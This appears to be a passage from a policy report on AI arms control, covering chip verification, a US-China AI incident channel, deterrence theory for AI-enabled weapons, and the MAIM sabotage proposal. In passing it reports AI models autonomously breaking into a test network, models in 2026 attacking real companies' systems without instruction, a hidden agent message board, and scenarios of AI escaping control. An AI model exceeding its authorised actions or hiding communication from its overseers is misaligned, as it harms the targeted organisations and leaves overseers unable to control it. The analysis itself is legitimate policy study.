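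Other countries would have to cooperate, because they host many of the chips and cloud services. The size of training run that triggers a declaration would have to be revised often as training became more efficient. A developer might also try to stay below that size by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

### Whether better monitoring solves the problem

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how verification had worked under three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to levels that governments had managed before. His conclusion applies to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips.

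Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived for 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each government was planning for nuclear war with the other, but they accepted the inspections because both wanted the missiles gone.

Baker calls for engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing private information. He also calls for governments to start verification early with an incomplete system, so that they can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. Without this work, he expects AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons were.

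Daley is less hopeful about the first preparation. He starts from research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A country has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that its rival could use in a war. Daley argues that in AI, solving one of the familiar problems of arms control can make another worse. Better software for analysing logs would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same logs. If governments restricted the logs to prevent this, some doubt about compliance would remain, and opponents of the treaty at home could use it to demand more intrusive checks.

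A rival might learn from records of chip use how many experiments a company runs, how often its hardware fails and when it is preparing a new model. Inspectors have also been involved in spying. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Both arguments depend on whether a device can confirm one fact and reveal nothing else. Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for decades. They designed instruments that would measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so that an inspector could confirm the warhead was real without learning how it was built. The host worries that such a device leaks information, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Prototypes exist, but no treaty has yet relied on one. Baker's first preparation is therefore harder than it sounds,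 although inspectors can test an AI chip far more freely than a live warhead.

Even perfect devices would not persuade a government that preferred to hide its work. Daley says his example makes sense only if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the side that is ahead thinks its lead could be permanent, it has no reason to warn anyone.

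### The state of the technology

Baker and several colleagues published a more detailed plan in 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It combines six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each approach missed half of all violations and the failures were independent, the six together would miss one violation in 64. In practice some would probably fail together, for instance if a government both tampered with the devices and intimidated the staff. According to the plan, engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

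Whistleblowers belong on the list because of cases like Pasechnik's. A secret AI project would need skilled people, and any of them might reveal it, even if its chips appeared in no inventory.

Verifying a chip's location has proved easier than verifying its use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software of this kind for its customers. The software could help with an inventory, but a smuggler would not install it. A chip in the right building may also be training a model its owner hasn't declared.

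### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to inspections. Their presidents decided in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that this first meeting made no meaningful progress.

The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. Days later Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and channel, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set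 up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people soon likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, or "red telephone". The hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, both governments had feared a war that neither wanted, and diplomatic messages had taken hours to get through. The hotline solved the one problem of delay by carrying written messages quickly between the leaders. The agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable, and operators tested the line constantly. The leaders first used it in earnest in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours.

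The AI channel is harder to make work, because speed is only part of the problem. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both sides knew they were in a crisis, but an AI incident may begin inside one company, and the other government will hear of it only if somebody recognises the danger and decides to admit it.

A less famous 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer match. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Officials on both sides knew what to report, and failing to report an accident could have been fatal if the other side mistook it for an attack.

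No comparable list exists for AI. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz observed that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

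At least some Chinese officials seem to want firmer rules. In October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the plans in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). It suggested that the two sides should first agree on which risks are serious, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to.

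US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest aims on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

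Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

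The leaders met in November as planned, but it is unclear whether the AI dialogue also took place. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next session as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result from a session. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

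Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States may have had good reasons, but the Chinese government could easily see the next American proposal to limit AI as an attempt to preserve an American advantage, as the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan.

A channel requires no such sacrifice from either side, which is probably why the two governments could agree on one. But it is useful only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine reports of small incidents would help build that habit and show each government what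 the other considers worth reporting.

Chernobyl shows how quickly governments can write such rules when they have to. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, countries meeting at the atomic agency adopted a convention that obliges members to give prompt notice of any nuclear accident that might affect their neighbours. An AI agent that escaped onto the internet would give off no radiation for other countries to detect, so they would depend more heavily on the government of the country where it escaped to report it.

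## What mutually assured destruction requires, and whether AI-enabled weapons meet it

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over inspections and set up a hotline, but each relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to deter the other. If AI-enabled weapons deterred attacks in the same way, rival states might restrain one another without a treaty.

### Punishment and denial

The economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the historian Biddle uses to explain coercion to military readers, distinguishes taking something by force from threatening to hurt someone unless they comply. A threat works only if the other side expects to avoid the harm by complying. A government that expects its enemy to bomb it regardless has no reason to hold back.

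In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder analysed the difference between threatening an attacker and being able to stop one. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with retaliation, such as the destruction of its cities. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a car with cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat, which encourage a thief to try another car.

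As Schaub (2009) explains, punishment raises the expected costs of defiance and denial lowers its expected benefits. A formula in *Deterrence theory*, an encyclopaedia article, puts both into one inequality. An attacker should hold back if:

chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > chance of success × benefit of success

Punishment increases the left side of the formula and denial reduces the right. The formula assumes that leaders weigh the odds calmly, which they may not do in a crisis.

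### The six conditions

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is deterrence by punishment in its most extreme form. Each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. For this to prevent a war, six things have to be true:

- Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines for this reason.
- The retaliation would do more damage than any leader would accept.
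- The victim knows who attacked. Satellites can see missile launches, and few countries have nuclear missiles to launch.
- Neither side has an adequate defence. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty that tightly limited their missile defences, which kept both of them vulnerable.
- Both sides understand which acts would bring retaliation. A nuclear explosion over a city is hard to mistake for anything else.
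- Leaders control their own weapons. A promise not to attack first is worth little from a government whose weapons might go off without orders.

Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its enemy could destroy 95% of them in a surprise attack. Twenty warheads would remain, and the enemy's leaders have to decide whether they could accept the damage those would do.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted the United States to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. His planners thought this would take the equivalent of about 400 one-megaton bombs, far more than twenty warheads would provide. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought political leaders were much easier to deter. He wrote in 1969 that they would regard a decision that brought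 even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history.

China's experience fits Bundy's view. For about two decades from the 1980s, China had only around 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and it evidently thought they were enough. But this is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether any American president would have attacked China without them.

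The average number of survivors can also be misleading. If each of the 400 warheads has an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that the attack destroys them all is 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million. Suppose instead that the warheads are on four submarines, 100 on each, and each submarine has an independent 5% chance of surviving. The average is still 20 warheads, but the chance that none survives is 0.95^4, or 81%, and a reckless leader might gamble on those odds. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI is making submarines and other moving targets easier to track, and that this endangers nuclear deterrence.

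### AI-enabled cyberattack

The best evidence of AI's current skill at attacking networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

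The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, as if they were an attacker who already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-built network, but it provides no evidence on whether they could hide from defenders or do lasting damage.

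A cyber arsenal would survive a first strike fairly easily, because a government can store copies of software in many places. Patching also does less to stop a model that can find a new route into a system in less than a day, though the model still needs chips, electricity and a connection.

Cyberattacks fall furthest short of MAD's requirements in the damage they cause. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion but did not destroy cities.

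AI may increase the damage cyberattacks can do. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that in August unidentified attackers were already using AI-generated scripts to probe the controllers that run pumps in American water and energy systems. Even so, no government can be sure in advance that its attack would cut off a rival's electricity for months. Nuclear powers proved their weapons worked by testing them, but a government that demonstrates a cyber weapon shows its rival which weaknesses to fix.

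It is also hard to know whom to punish. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against government, police and other important organisations worldwide. The notice lists network addresses the attackers used, but warns that cloud companies may since have reassigned them to innocent customers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI identified no culprits. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, criminals and state-sponsored groups both use Artex, the AI attack tool at the centre of the warnings, so recognising the software doesn't identify the attacker.

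Investigators often identify the attacker eventually. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack. But hackers can leave false clues, as Russian officers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with software that seemed to come from North Korea. A leader who has to respond within hours may not know enough about who attacked to retaliate.

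Governments also haven't agreed on when hacking becomes an act of war. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, but it deliberately didn't say how severe the attack would have to be. The victim may struggle to tell spying from preparation for sabotage, since both begin with the same kind of break-in.

Leaders' control of these weapons is doubtful too. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks described in the FBI's notice. But during tests in 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems that nobody had told them to attack. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. If an AI model broke into a rival country's power company without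 orders during a crisis, the rival might well refuse to believe it was an accident.

### Cheap attacks and attackers with little to lose

The deterrence formula shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose a government values disabling a rival's ports at 10 units and has an 80% chance of success, so its expected gain is 8. The rival threatens retaliation that would inflict a loss of 40. If retaliation were certain, that loss would far outweigh the gain. But if the rival has only a 30% chance of convincingly identifying the attacker, and a 50% chance of then retaliating, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6, and the attack becomes worthwhile.

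Nuclear deterrence can work with much more doubt about retaliation because the punishment is so severe. If retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, even a 1% chance of it means an expected loss of 10, which outweighs the expected gain of 8.

Low cost makes punishment harder because more people can attack. ThreatRoundup reports that GitHub, which hosted Artex, removed it on October 8. Of the 8,427 Artex control panels counted on the public internet between June and late November, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate security researchers, but no government could credibly threaten to retaliate against thousands of separate users, most of whom would do too little harm to justify a military response.

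Criminal gangs have no cities to lose, and many live in countries whose police leave them alone. A victim country can put pressure on the government that shelters them, but this depends on that government wanting something from the victim. In 2021 President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against ransomware gangs, and in January 2022 Russia arrested several members of one called REvil. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation largely ended.

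### Drones and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human instructions, and a drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Most drones in the war in Ukraine have been neither autonomous nor part of a swarm. A pilot steers them, although on some models software takes over for the final approach so that the drone can still hit its target if the radio link is jammed.

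Drones would easily survive a first strike. Ukraine built about two million in 2024, in workshops scattered around the country. In June 2025 it hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases.

The damage from the war in Ukraine has been enormous but gradual. By 2025, drones were by many estimates causing most of the casualties at the front. The Russian and Ukrainian armies had together suffered more than a million killed and wounded, yet both governments kept fighting. Mutually assured destruction depends on leaders imagining the loss of their country in an afternoon, and casualties that come a few hundred at a time give them no comparable moment at which to stop.

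MAD requires that defence be hopeless, but defences against drones work fairly well. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys, and Ukraine said it had stopped about 750. Israel and its allies shot down nearly all of the roughly 170 drones that Iran sent in April 2024. A larger swarm might exhaust such defences, because they sometimes use a missile costing millions of dollars to destroy a drone costing tens of thousands.

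Armies usually know who is sending drones at them in an open war, but outside war the sender may be unclear. When drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours in September 2025, neither Danish police nor anyone else could say publicly who had flown them.

Drones are now used so widely that no shared threshold remains for when their use would trigger retaliation. In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and the allies strengthened their air defences but did not strike Russia. Russia's own nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists a mass launch of drones across its border among the events that could justify a nuclear response. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without provoking a nuclear response. By the end of 2025, governments had discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United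 Nations for more than a decade without agreeing a treaty.

Greater autonomy would also weaken leaders' control. A pilot who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier makes one error, but software that makes the same mistake can repeat it with every drone in a swarm.

### Which weapons could come closest

A swarm large enough to threaten a whole city might satisfy the damage condition. If one drone in 20 killed somebody, killing 100,000 people would take two million drones, about as many as Ukraine built in 2024. A single missile with a nuclear warhead can kill that many. The attacker would also have to get all the drones within range at nearly the same time, while the defender tried to stop them.

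A pathogen designed with AI's help could kill on a nuclear scale, and vaccines might come too late. But it could spread back to the attacker's people, and the victims might never learn who released it. It would fail the conditions of control and attribution, so the prospect of mutual ruin would not reliably deter anyone.

AI-enabled weapons would probably come closest to mutually assured destruction if two states each prepared a cyberattack on the other's national infrastructure in advance. In February 2024, American agencies said Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Suppose each country had such access to the other's networks, and AI made it possible to shut down most of the other's power and water for months. Each could then ruin the other even after being attacked, because its software would already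 be inside the other's systems. The victim could also guess who was responsible, since few states could do this and the attack would probably come during an open dispute.

This would still be less stable than nuclear MAD. Defenders can find hidden software and remove it, and AI helps them search. Neither side could be sure its weapon still worked, and neither could show its weapon to the other without losing it. A leader who suspected that the rival was about to find the weapon would have a reason to use it first, the temptation that submarines were meant to remove.

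### Threatening other kinds of retaliation

A victim doesn't have to respond to an AI-enabled attack with AI. Under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. In that case, its nuclear arsenal could already survive the attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return, so only the attacker's identity and the threshold for nuclear retaliation would be in doubt.

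Doubts about who attacked and what would trigger retaliation shrink as the attack gets larger. A government that wants concessions usually has to reveal itself to ask for them. The victim can also base its threshold for retaliation on the number of deaths or the length of a blackout, regardless of the weapon. No state has used a cyberattack to kill large numbers of people. Deterrence may be part of the reason, though states may also have lacked the ability or seen nothing to gain.

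The threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable after a smaller attack. Few people would expect a president to risk nuclear war over a week of closed ports. Schelling's partial answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government need not promise to start a nuclear war if the crisis itself creates some risk of one. That risk might restrain a cautious state, but an aggressive one could keep each attack small enough to make the risk seem remote.

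Threats of nuclear retaliation can deter the largest attacks by states, because nuclear weapons still meet the conditions for mutually assured destruction, whether or not the attacker's AI-enabled weapons do.

### What denial can do

Denial works against attackers whom nobody can identify or punish. It also leaves less room for misunderstanding. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points out that the defender responds when the enemy attacks, so neither side has to guess what will trigger retaliation. If denial fails to deter an attack, the defence may still stop it.

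In the earlier example, better defences might cut the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 40%. The attacker's expected gain would then fall from 8 to 4, below the expected punishment of 6, so the doubtful threat of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack.

Cold War strategists had a reason to distrust denial, because under MAD a country with a very good missile defence might be tempted to strike first. The political theorist Amadae notes that Schelling sought to defend MAD, while Robert Jervis associated denial with strategists such as Herman Kahn, who belonged to a rival school that planned for the use of nuclear weapons. The worry about missile defence applies poorly to AI-enabled attacks, because they have not created mutually assured destruction for a defence to upset, and a hospital can repair its software without threatening anyone.

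The attackers the NCSC observed in autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, so ordinary security practice could have stopped nearly all of them. Martin reports that the attack tools are also easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. Because these tools act faster than people can, the FBI recommends automatically cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and having staff review these decisions afterwards.

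But Zero Energy followed many of those good practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through every time. The two findings are compatible, because the NCSC was describing attackers who mostly rely on cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while the institute tested one of the strongest models with its safeguards off. If open models become as skilled within months, the NCSC's reassurance may not last. A live security team might have noticed the intrusion, but the test does not show how much that would have helped.

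David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But defenders are benefiting. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

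Cheap attacks also mean that defences must be stronger. If a successful break-in earns $100,000, an attacker who pays a human team $20,000 per attempt breaks even if one attempt in five succeeds. At $168 per attempt, one success in about 600 is enough. The $168 covers only the computing in the institute's test, and real criminals have other expenses. Still, a defence that made hacking unprofitable for human teams may not make it unprofitable for AI agents.

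A country can also make a successful attack less rewarding. *Deterrence by Denial* (2021) counts resilience as a form of denial for this reason. Around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine copied important government data to servers abroad, so Russia gained less by attacking its data centres. In the ports example, spare equipment and tested backups might let the ports reopen quickly enough to cut the value of the attack from 10 units to 5. The attacker's expected gain would again be 4, even if the attack still succeeded 80% of the time.

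## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government could also use denial much earlier, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate it, before the rival has built anything to attack with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

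"Superintelligence Strategy" was written partly to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China commission had recommended a few months before the paper came out. It describes the project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot. It predicts that China would not wait to find out whether the United States would use superintelligence to dominate it or would lose control of the system.

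"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a decisive lead in AI will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In its example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. Rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, because a state that controlled the result might develop weapons that could defeat their nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would put everyone in danger.

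Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would find out about such a project and could stop it. They say that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Nobody can yet defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before it is finished, so racing is not worthwhile. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have recognised it.

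### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by severity. They argue that both sides should know this ranking so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, watching their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
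| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Sabotage is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hiding it helps the attacker avoid a crisis but makes the sabotage less effective as a warning. A developer who blames a software bug will fix it and carry on, without realising that a foreign government wanted the project to stop.

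The paper recommends several ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also build the centres far from cities so that a strike killed fewer people. Inspections would help them tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, and an AI inspector might one day examine a site and report only whether it had broken the rules. The two sides could also install joint off-switches. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give governments a reason to accept verification.

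One of these measures conflicts with another part of the paper's strategy, which is for developers to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favour MAIM might avoid the highest level of computer security so that rival states can see and disrupt projects. But terrorists and criminals could also find any weakness that a company left for Chinese intelligence.

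### Stopping a project before any attack

Under mutually assured destruction, a country retaliates after an enemy attacks, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a rival's AI project before any attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage, which ruins the project whoever is responsible.

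This is a fair answer to anyone who only checks whether MAIM meets the conditions for MAD. It works less well at the top of the escalation ladder, where a government threatens targets unrelated to AI. That is a threat of punishment, so the rival has to know who is making it and what would satisfy them.

"Preemption" is also a generous word for such sabotage. Strategists usually call it preemption to strike an enemy who is about to attack, and prevention to strike one who might become dangerous later. Sabotaging a company that is training a model is closer to prevention. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their argument depends on the project really being such a bid, which the attacker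 would have to judge from outside.

MAIM also differs from Cold War deterrence in what it leaves open to attack. Each superpower hid its missiles in submarines and left its cities exposed, whereas MAIM would leave AI projects exposed and spare cities. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

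### When racing still pays

A simple model shows how much sabotage has to achieve. A state races if

q(1 − ds)V > K

Here q is the project's chance of success if nobody interferes, d is the chance that rivals detect the project, and s is the share of q that sabotage then removes. V is the value of the prize, and K is the cost of trying.

Take the invented values q = 0.3, d = 0.8, V = 100 and K = 8. Without sabotage, racing has an expected value of 30. If sabotage halves a detected project's chance of success (s = 0.5), the value falls to 0.3 × 0.6 × 100, or 18, which is still well above the cost of 8. If sabotage always stops a detected project (s = 1), the value is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6, and racing is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is about s = 0.92, so in this example sabotage deters racing only if it is almost certain to stop a detected project.

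A larger prize makes deterrence harder. If V is 200, racing is worth 12 even when s = 1, and rivals would have to detect about 87% of projects to make racing worth less than zero. This is a problem for MAIM, since the whole reason for threatening sabotage is that the prize might be enormous.

In the model, a state that holds back gains and loses nothing. When sabotage always works (s = 1), racing loses 2 units on average (6 − 8). But suppose holding back leaves a 5% chance that a rival wins in secret, which would lose the state 100 units, and racing would remove that danger. Holding back then loses 5 units on average, more than racing does, so the state still races.

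The risk of losing control, however, makes a project less attractive. If a fifth of successful projects ended in a disaster with a loss of 400 units, the average prize would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. A government that believed this would not need a threat to stop it. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

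The model also leaves out the saboteur. It doesn't account for whether a government would carry out its threat, how much harm a war would do, or what happens if the victim tries again. RAND's published mathematical model of the choice to race similarly compares the perceived benefits of being first with the perceived risks.

### Whether a lead would bring dominance

If a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage, nobody has a good reason to attack over it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that AI advanced without a sudden jump from 2022 to 2025, and that China stayed only about six months behind. They add that China could steal the leading model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate whatever AI the United States had built. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in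 others. Even a brilliant scientific idea takes years of testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They quote Sam Altman, who wrote that progress would be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. They argue that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about this. Steady progress so far doesn't refute their argument, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI.

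MAIM, however, works only if AI progresses at the right speed. Delaney observes that if progress is too slow, nobody gains a decisive lead, and if it is too fast, rivals have no time to react. He thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks detection is MAIM's weakest point. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or sabotage a harmless project and start a needless conflict. In his example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and officials in Washington conclude that it is racing ahead.

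False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a government watches 100 large AI projects, five of which are bids for dominance. It recognises 80% of the bids, the detection rate in the model above, and mistakes 10% of the ordinary projects for bids. It gets four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones. If it acted on all of them, about 70% of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

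Arnold lists four reasons why watching a rival is hard:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials and developers in the United States in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, often at several sites.
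- A spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat the spying as part of the race.

Events in 2026 support his view. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, and even OpenAI's leaders did not know about their own agents' message board.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They suggest that governments treat a large fleet of AI systems doing research on their own as the line that nobody may cross. In most projections, they say, such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to stop it.

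The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why this line is hard to enforce. Developers already use AI in their research and will hand a little more of that research to AI each year, so there may be no point at which an attack looks clearly justified. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

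Hendrycks has not said exactly what would trigger MAIM either. When the host of a Lawfare interview suggested that an AI system with superhuman skill at hacking or making biological weapons would be enough, Hendrycks answered that "it would depend".

He and Khoja defend this kind of ambiguity by comparing it to American policy on cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. But the comparison is flawed, because a country can easily avoid that threshold by not attacking the American power grid. A country with an AI industry is always doing some AI research, and it can't know how much it can do without provoking sabotage unless somebody tells it.

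### Whether sabotage would stop the project

MIRI expects most sabotage to delay projects. Developers watch a model's performance closely and save copies during training, so if hackers spoil a run, the developer can return to the last good copy. In a hundred-day run with daily copies, the developer loses about a day of progress if staff notice the sabotage at once, but could lose weeks if they don't. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. MIRI admits this is a small sample.

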